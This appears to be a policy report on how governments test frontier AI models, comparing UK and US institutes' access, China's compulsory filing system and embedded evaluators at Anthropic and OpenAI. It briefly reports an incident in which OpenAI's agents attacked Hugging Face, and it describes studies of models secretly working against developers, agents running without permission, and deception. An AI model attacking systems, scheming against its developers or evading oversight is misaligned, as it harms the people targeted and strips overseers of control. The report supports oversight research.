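The Kimi K3 assessment shows that the institutes can test a model more fully when they have its weights. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 but didn't plan to publish the weights until later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted let the institutes run only some of their tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which made the result less certain than those for other models. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 much more fully that month because it had the weights.

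The early versions of GPT-4 and o1 that OpenAI supplied limited testers' conclusions in a similar way. Better software might have saved the institutes some time with o1, but it couldn't have given testers a later version of either model.

### Skill and bargaining power

Better tools made the institutes more useful to developers, which probably made some companies more willing to cooperate. In 2023, a company that lent AISI a model for a few days would have been helping a new office work out what to test. Such a company now gets results from a large set of hacking tests, including private ones that the model can't have seen in training.

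It is less clear that developers found it harder to refuse to cooperate. Inspect is free, so a developer can run it on its own models and keep the results private. AISI's unpublished tests, staff and links to classified knowledge are harder to copy, and they give a developer more reason to deal with the institute than the software does.

An institute could still use the tools to put pressure on a reluctant developer, by threatening to test the public version on release day and publish the results within a week or two. But the developer's filters and usage limits would weaken such a test, and the institutes have seldom used this kind of publicity against American companies. AISI keeps most of its results anonymous, and officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports.

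Access improved as the tools got better, but officials and companies were also becoming more worried about hacking, so it's hard to give the tools much of the credit. September 2026 is better evidence, because AISI had Inspect, its private tests and a public supercomputer and still didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release. Its skill gave it nothing to withhold that mattered more to Anthropic than good relations with the White House.

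Open-weight models make a break with developers a little less harmful to governments, which could use them for defense as well as research. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. But with better testing tools, an institute loses more when a developer cancels its access to a closed model, because the institute could have learned more from each week of access.

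## What does China's compulsory filing system show?

China's government can keep a generative AI service from the public until officials are satisfied with it. It began doing this in 2023, three years before the European Commission could fine a frontier developer under the AI Act. But Chinese officials mainly check a model's outputs, especially about politics, and companies run many of the tests themselves.

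### From algorithm filing to launch

The system began with recommendation algorithms. According to a law firm's overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, have covered news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shopping since March 2022. A company must file details of its algorithm and do a security assessment if its service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilize people. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, quotes the article on filing, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file, so the filing duty was to notify the regulator rather than get its permission.

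In January 2023, a second set of rules extended these duties to "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and voices. Companies that supplied the technology to other businesses also had to file. Seven authorities then issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 of the measures repeats the duties to assess security and file the algorithm.

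The written duties changed little, but officials began to apply them much more strictly. A company with a generative AI product now files its algorithm with the central CAC and its service with the provincial CAC, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise, a pseudonymous researcher, that the algorithm filing was largely a formality and the service filing was much harder.

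For the service filing, the company submits a report on its own security assessment, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so that officials can use the model before launch. If the officials don't like the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again. The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*.

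If an app only calls another company's filed model over the internet, the company that built the app can usually register it with the local CAC office, which is easier than the full filing. A company that offers the public an open-weight model from its own servers, or changes a model's weights, probably needs the full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells help with the process.

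### What falls outside

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. ChinaTalk adds that the system also excludes military research and Chinese companies' overseas services. A developer could therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without filing anything.

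Officials interpret "public" broadly. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the system covers all public-facing AI services, including models that customers access through their own software. Some industry insiders told Bit Wise that it had also covered products meant only for businesses.

Officials find it harder to follow new versions of a filed model, which at the frontier can be far more capable than the version they tested. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. But ChinaTalk notes that the register tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one "DeepSeek" entry, and that few developers filed again when they updated their models in 2022 and 2023.

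### How a company tests its model

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It is recommended rather than legally binding, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark that companies have to meet in practice. Developers, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard used to assess their own services.

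The standard lists 31 risks in five categories:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the system or spreading pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy
- two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answer in sensitive services such as medical information.

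The company has to sample each source before collecting training data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company can't use that source. It has to sample the data again after collection, then filter everything that remains. It also has to build a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. The table shows the main checks that follow.

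| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
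| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last check stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every awkward subject. The test questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other topics.

The pass rates apply to the whole test, so a model can pass while failing every question on one subject. For example, a company needs only 50 questions out of 2,000 on inciting separatism, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%. Similarly, the refusal test needs only 20 questions out of 500 on that subject, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered all 12 could still refuse 96% of the questions.

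A company can hire an outside agency to run these tests, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* (Bit Wise) reported that almost none had done so. The tests also use simple questions and answers, with no attempt to trick the model, so a company could pass with a model that gives a banned answer when a user rephrases the question.

Officials' own tests are probably stricter, though less is known about them. According to Bit Wise's sources, the tests focus on content, and some agencies may run them on the CAC's behalf. Provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard does. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions, at least ten times the standard's minimum.

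### Many approvals and no published refusals

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed national filing for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or functions locally, according to the latest official count, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). There were 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

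The CAC publishes successful filings but not failed ones. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can keep adjusting its model and trying again. But if the company runs out of money or falls behind its rivals in the meantime, the delay could have much the same effect as a refusal. In May 2024, a Chinese news outlet estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. Officials hadn't necessarily blocked the rest, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

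Removals are easier to document. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores have taken down apps that didn't comply and now ask for a filing number before listing new ones. In July 2026, the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The bulletin's summary doesn't specify how many lacked a filing or what happened to each product. None of these sources names a leading model that officials kept off the market.

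Scholars disagree about whether to call this a licensing system. Angela Zhang emphasizes that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them. The two filings may explain much of the disagreement, because Zhang's description fits the easy one and Sheehan's fits the hard one. For public chatbots, Sheehan's view is more convincing, since a company that can't launch without a number in effect needs permission. Pi and colleagues point out that the law doesn't explicitly provide for the repeated consultations and tests, so this permission depends partly on how officials choose to work.

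### Scoring the filing system

The scores depend on what the developer wants to do with its model.

| Measure | A service for the Chinese public | A model kept for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 1 | 0 |
| Information | 2 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 3 | 0 |
| Exit | 2 to 3 | 0 |

For a public service, the penalties include fines, removal and, in extreme cases, criminal charges, but the ban on launching matters most. A company can't legally open its service if it withholds its test results or a test account, so it has little reason to refuse, as with drug regulation. The UK institute has no power to block a launch.

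When developers cooperate, though, the UK institute often gets deeper access. It has tested models with some safeguards switched off, while a test account presumably gives Chinese officials the same product that users will get. A test account is enough to check how a chatbot will answer the public's questions about politics, but not to measure dangerous abilities.

A small Chinese company would score 3 on exit because it can't easily do without its home market, while the government has more than a thousand other services. A score of 2 is fairer for a leading developer. The government wants such companies to compete with American ones, and some officials hesitate to regulate too much for that reason, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025).

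The second column covers only the filing system. Chinese officials may well have other ways to put pressure on a company that keeps its best model to itself.

### Hacking and biological weapons

Chinese standards once mentioned the dangers that most concern the American and British institutes. In a 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to focus on the risk that someone would use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But Bit Wise notes that the document gave no details on these risks, and that the committee dropped the passage when it drafted the national standard three months later.

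None of the 31 risks in the final standard is specifically about hacking or weapons. A company could count instructions for a biological weapon under "endangering national security", so a model that gave them might lose marks. But this would test only whether the model answers a direct question, not whether it has the knowledge. A 90% pass rate would also be far too low for this risk, because one accurate answer could be enough to do harm.

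The standard does require companies to check their models for hidden backdoors and monitor them for malicious inputs. These measures protect the model from attackers but do little to stop them from using it against others.

The government could eventually build on other rules to address more severe threats, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The paper cites guidelines on responding to emergencies involving generative AI and an October 2025 update of the Cybersecurity Law, which added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. China still had no comprehensive AI law in the autumn of 2026, although one had been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The same work finds that the current rules don't cover AI agents at all.

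Anthropic's Mythos made both Chinese and American officials more concerned about hacking. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in the CAC's journal that Mythos and an OpenAI model were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). But the first of the six AI risks he listed was the threat to China's political and ideological security.

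State-backed testing was also expanding. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July. It addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. Testing for these two problems would not show whether a model could break into a power company's network.

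Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China can already control the release of a model like Mythos. This is true if a Chinese developer wants to sell the model to the public as a chatbot, because officials could withhold its filing number indefinitely. But they would first have to notice the danger, and the standard doesn't require the developer to look for it. If the developer offered the model only to a few selected companies, as Anthropic did with Mythos, it might not need to file.

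### Models that anyone can download

The filing system has a larger gap when it comes to open-weight models. A filing number lets a company offer a service in China, but it has no effect on someone in another country who downloads the weights, runs them privately and undoes the training that satisfied the CAC. For example, the CAC may have tested Z.ai's own chatbot thoroughly, but that testing doesn't limit what people do with copies of GLM-5.3 on their own computers.

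The Chinese government could restrict publication instead. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change as models like GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026), a short report on a technology news site, says that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance that month to discuss limiting access to advanced models. Restricting publication would have a drawback, because open-weight models have helped Chinese developers win users around the world.

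### State knowledge or paperwork?

Pi and colleagues make the best case that filing adds to what a state knows. The public can learn little from a single entry, but the entries together show who is building what. By November 2025, the registers held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organizations. About three-quarters of these organizations had filed only one algorithm, while Tencent had filed 33. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company became famous abroad. Officials see much more, since companies also submit technical details that the CAC doesn't publish.

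The government can also expand the system without rebuilding it. It designed the process for recommendation algorithms, then extended it to chatbots, and later to AI that runs on phones and services that imitate human companions. Adding a hacking test would require new skills and deeper access, but not a new regulator or a new way to stop a launch.

Others see the filings as mostly paperwork. A Beijing tech worker cited by Bit Wise argued that companies can use forbidden training data and hide it. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. Some local governments also reward filing, which gives companies a reason to file even when officials learn little from it. Shenzhen, for example, has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

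The CAC's workload makes this concern more serious. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was already struggling to keep up in 2024, when it had approved fewer than 200 services in total. It approved 133 in September and October 2026 alone. It may have hired more testers or become more efficient, but it may also be checking each model less carefully.

The filing system is more than paperwork for political content, because officials use the models themselves and can make a company wait for months. It is closer to paperwork for dangerous capabilities. The CAC probably knows more than any Western regulator about which companies offer AI services and how they filter answers, but the filing rules don't require those companies to find out whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

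## Would compulsion give testers better access than consent?

A legal right to test a model doesn't guarantee a good test. Chinese officials can require a test account before a chatbot launches. The UK institute has to ask for access, yet it has often learned more about what a model can do. Supporters of voluntary testing take this as a sign that developers share more with people who can't punish them. Supporters of compulsion reply that voluntary access lasts only as long as the developer, and sometimes the White House, wants it to.

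### The case for consent

Anthropic's Mythos is the best example in favor of voluntary access. AISI evaluated the model in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. The European Commission, which was about to gain the power to fine Anthropic, was still asking for access in May. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

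The Commission's powers weren't yet in force, so this doesn't show that they would have failed. AISI had also worked with Anthropic for two years, while the EU still had to negotiate how it would keep the model secure. Even so, Anthropic lent a dangerous model to AISI, which could only give advice, months before it lent one to the EU.

Developers have an obvious reason to be more guarded with a regulator than with a voluntary partner. An engineer can tell a partner that a safety test went badly, but if the listener can fine the company, its lawyers will want to check the answer first. US officials accepted a version of this argument in November, when they reportedly moved to limit companies' liability to get more incident reports.

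Laws may also require the wrong test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test models mostly in their final form, shortly before release. But a model might do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally, and many risks depend on how well the developer monitors it. Apollo argues that testing the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. If Parliament had passed a law based on the Bletchley plan in 2023, the law would probably have required tests just before release, and officials might still be enforcing it.

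Testers also need help from the people who built the model. In February and March 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company provided its most capable internal models, including their full reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR thanked the companies' staff for working out a process that had no template. A government could demand the same material, but it would still need somebody to explain it.

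Meta's decision to let a small nonprofit study its internal models is good evidence for consent. Meta did this even though it has refused to sign the EU code and isn't among the developers that CAISI and AISI have publicly named as giving them access.

### The case for compulsion

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the main British case for compulsion in July 2026. According to MLex, it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and step in when someone identified a harm. It argued that AISI's work was disconnected from regulation, so AISI could find a danger that no one had the power to prevent. Ritchie similarly points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but can't make it do so.

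The proposal would give a regulator the power to act on AISI's findings, which a right of access alone would not. It would also protect against a developer withdrawing access just when a model becomes dangerous. British access had looked fragile even before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI having tested it. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes a July briefing for MPs. The next day, a Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to count "even on its allies".

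A British law would only partly solve that problem, because it couldn't bind the White House. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees fit the events of September better than a testing law, though a developer could still refuse unless its own government made it cooperate.

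Consent also lets developers choose their testers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic and dated 22 September, the day the model was released. AISI reportedly didn't get the model before release. If so, a private American group had access that an allied government lacked.

METR did 12 of the 15 evaluations on the same list in partnership with developers. The other three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. A new company with a closed model could refuse to cooperate, and METR would probably have only the public product to test.

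Testers may also hold back criticism to keep their access. In its four-company study, METR let participants withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR is unusually frank in attributing some of these choices to its need for good relationships with the companies.

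Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is close to ordinary editing. The companies' ability to withdraw silently is more worrying, because if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn when the results looked bad, readers might never have known. Importantly, METR did negotiate terms that gave the companies no right to approve the final report.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. The companies then interpreted their promises very differently.

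Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does, because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

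METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. But Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so interpreting them broadly would let it require more redactions.

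OpenAI announced agreements with four groups a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group has a specific task:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.
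- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal calculations, is helping to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, so counting four independent assessors slightly overstates the outside scrutiny.

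Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.

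Transluce has less time and less freedom to publish. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's six weeks of access start in early December and that OpenAI decides whether to grant more. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

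The table compares three of these arrangements with the position of US examiners of national banks, whose powers come from federal law.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks | As long as the regulator wants |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with selected tests and records | All the bank's affairs |
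| Limits on publication | Redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | OpenAI can request redactions and delays; nothing on internal-only models | The regulator normally keeps reports confidential |
| Can the company refuse more access? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said OpenAI's program fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably put off an employee with a serious concern.

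OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Its program still gives outsiders access to unreleased models and training records, access that the EU's AI Office might struggle to demand.

### How bank examiners differ

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic later compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fits their daily work, since both are outsiders who sit near the people they are checking, see internal records and can ask follow-up questions without waiting for a formal report.

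METR has much less authority than bank examiners do. US law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. Bank regulators can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, while METR can only report one.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. The ban on vetoing publication answers some of the criticism, but the announced terms give METR no legal right to continued access.

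Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would fail the conflict-of-interest rules for financial auditors. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, which removes one common conflict, but the companies give it free use of their models.

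A law wouldn't guarantee independent or effective examiners either. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, found that its supervisors had identified serious problems but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them. A right of entry makes it harder for a company to refuse access, but officials still have to act on what they find.

### Would a law let testers publish more?

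METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is its first large assessment of this kind and the best test so far of what consent allows. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

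METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two and that the company called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one.

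METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A tester afraid of losing access might have left out the second point.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced for the embedded team in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this would keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

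Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for more information. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that it couldn't provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR, a private nonprofit, had therefore seen evidence that Anthropic withheld from a parliamentary committee.

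A regulator with legal powers could probably get that evidence, but might not publish it. Bank examination reports are normally confidential. California and China also withhold from the public much of what developers file. METR, by contrast, could tell the public that it disagreed with Anthropic.

A rule can protect publication if it is written to do so. The EU code, for example, limits retaliation against evaluators and delays in publishing their findings. Parliament or Congress could make similar promises compulsory without making every document public.

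Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that better access for auditors should come first. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, so auditors have no standard to apply. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards, instead of relying on an evaluator's private judgment. This argument supports compulsory disclosure more strongly than compulsory testing, although developers would raise the same objection, that it helps their rivals.

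### Does cooperation survive a legal duty?

Supporters of consent are right that a company can meet a legal deadline with the least helpful documents its lawyers will allow, and that a small institute may not notice what is missing. But voluntary disclosure can also provide little information, as the EU's AI Office found with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the summer's incidents.

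Companies also seem to keep cooperating after governments gain power over them. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU although the AI Act may not have required it. Anthropic promised officials more access and help with testing to settle the dispute over the June export order. These companies may have been trying to avoid something worse, but testers still benefited.

Developers were also under pressure when they agreed to the voluntary arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI opened their offices after a series of alarming incidents, and both had signed the White House accord, which included a pledge to work with outside evaluators. It is hard to know how much access they would have offered without that pressure. A legal minimum would protect testers' access if the pressure faded, and developers could still offer more.

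If the law kept AISI as an adviser and had a separate regulator enforce the rules, engineers might go on speaking frankly to AISI. But if AISI passed everything it learned to the regulator, companies would soon treat the two as one body. If it passed on nothing, Britain would still have the gap between finding a danger and preventing it that the Ada Lovelace Institute complained about. A workable compromise might require AISI to report only serious dangers, under criteria that developers could read in advance.

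### Who should be able to stop a release?

Many objections to compulsion are objections to giving officials control over releases. David Sacks was defending the administration's "pro-innovation" strategy, not objecting to tests, when he warned in June against restricting access to American models. Investors and executives told Axios they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

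Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The June export order gave it more reason than most to want one. Under the bill Anthropic circulated in October, officials would have to show a court that the danger was imminent and catastrophic. The Ada Lovelace Institute would let a regulator set conditions before release, so officials wouldn't have to wait for an emergency. Both proposals involve compulsion, but they differ on how much officials would have to prove, and when.

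The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to limit official discretion while keeping the US process voluntary. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on developers for funding. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

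The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. The executive order sets none, so a company can't tell why officials rejected it and accepted a competitor. These are sensible changes, and developers might cooperate more readily if they trusted the process. But a developer could still refuse, and the research centers would then have no unreleased model to assess.

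A government could also require developers to submit models for testing without giving the testers any say over release. This would answer much of Sacks's objection and still guarantee that officials knew about new models before their release. Developers might reasonably worry that another part of the government would use the results against them, as the Commerce Department used Amazon's findings in June. They would have less to fear if the same law specified who could see the results and what evidence officials needed to stop a release.

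Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legislature could start by making METR's October terms binding on every frontier developer. Evaluators would then have a right of entry that no company could cancel, but someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluators and rule on disputed redactions.
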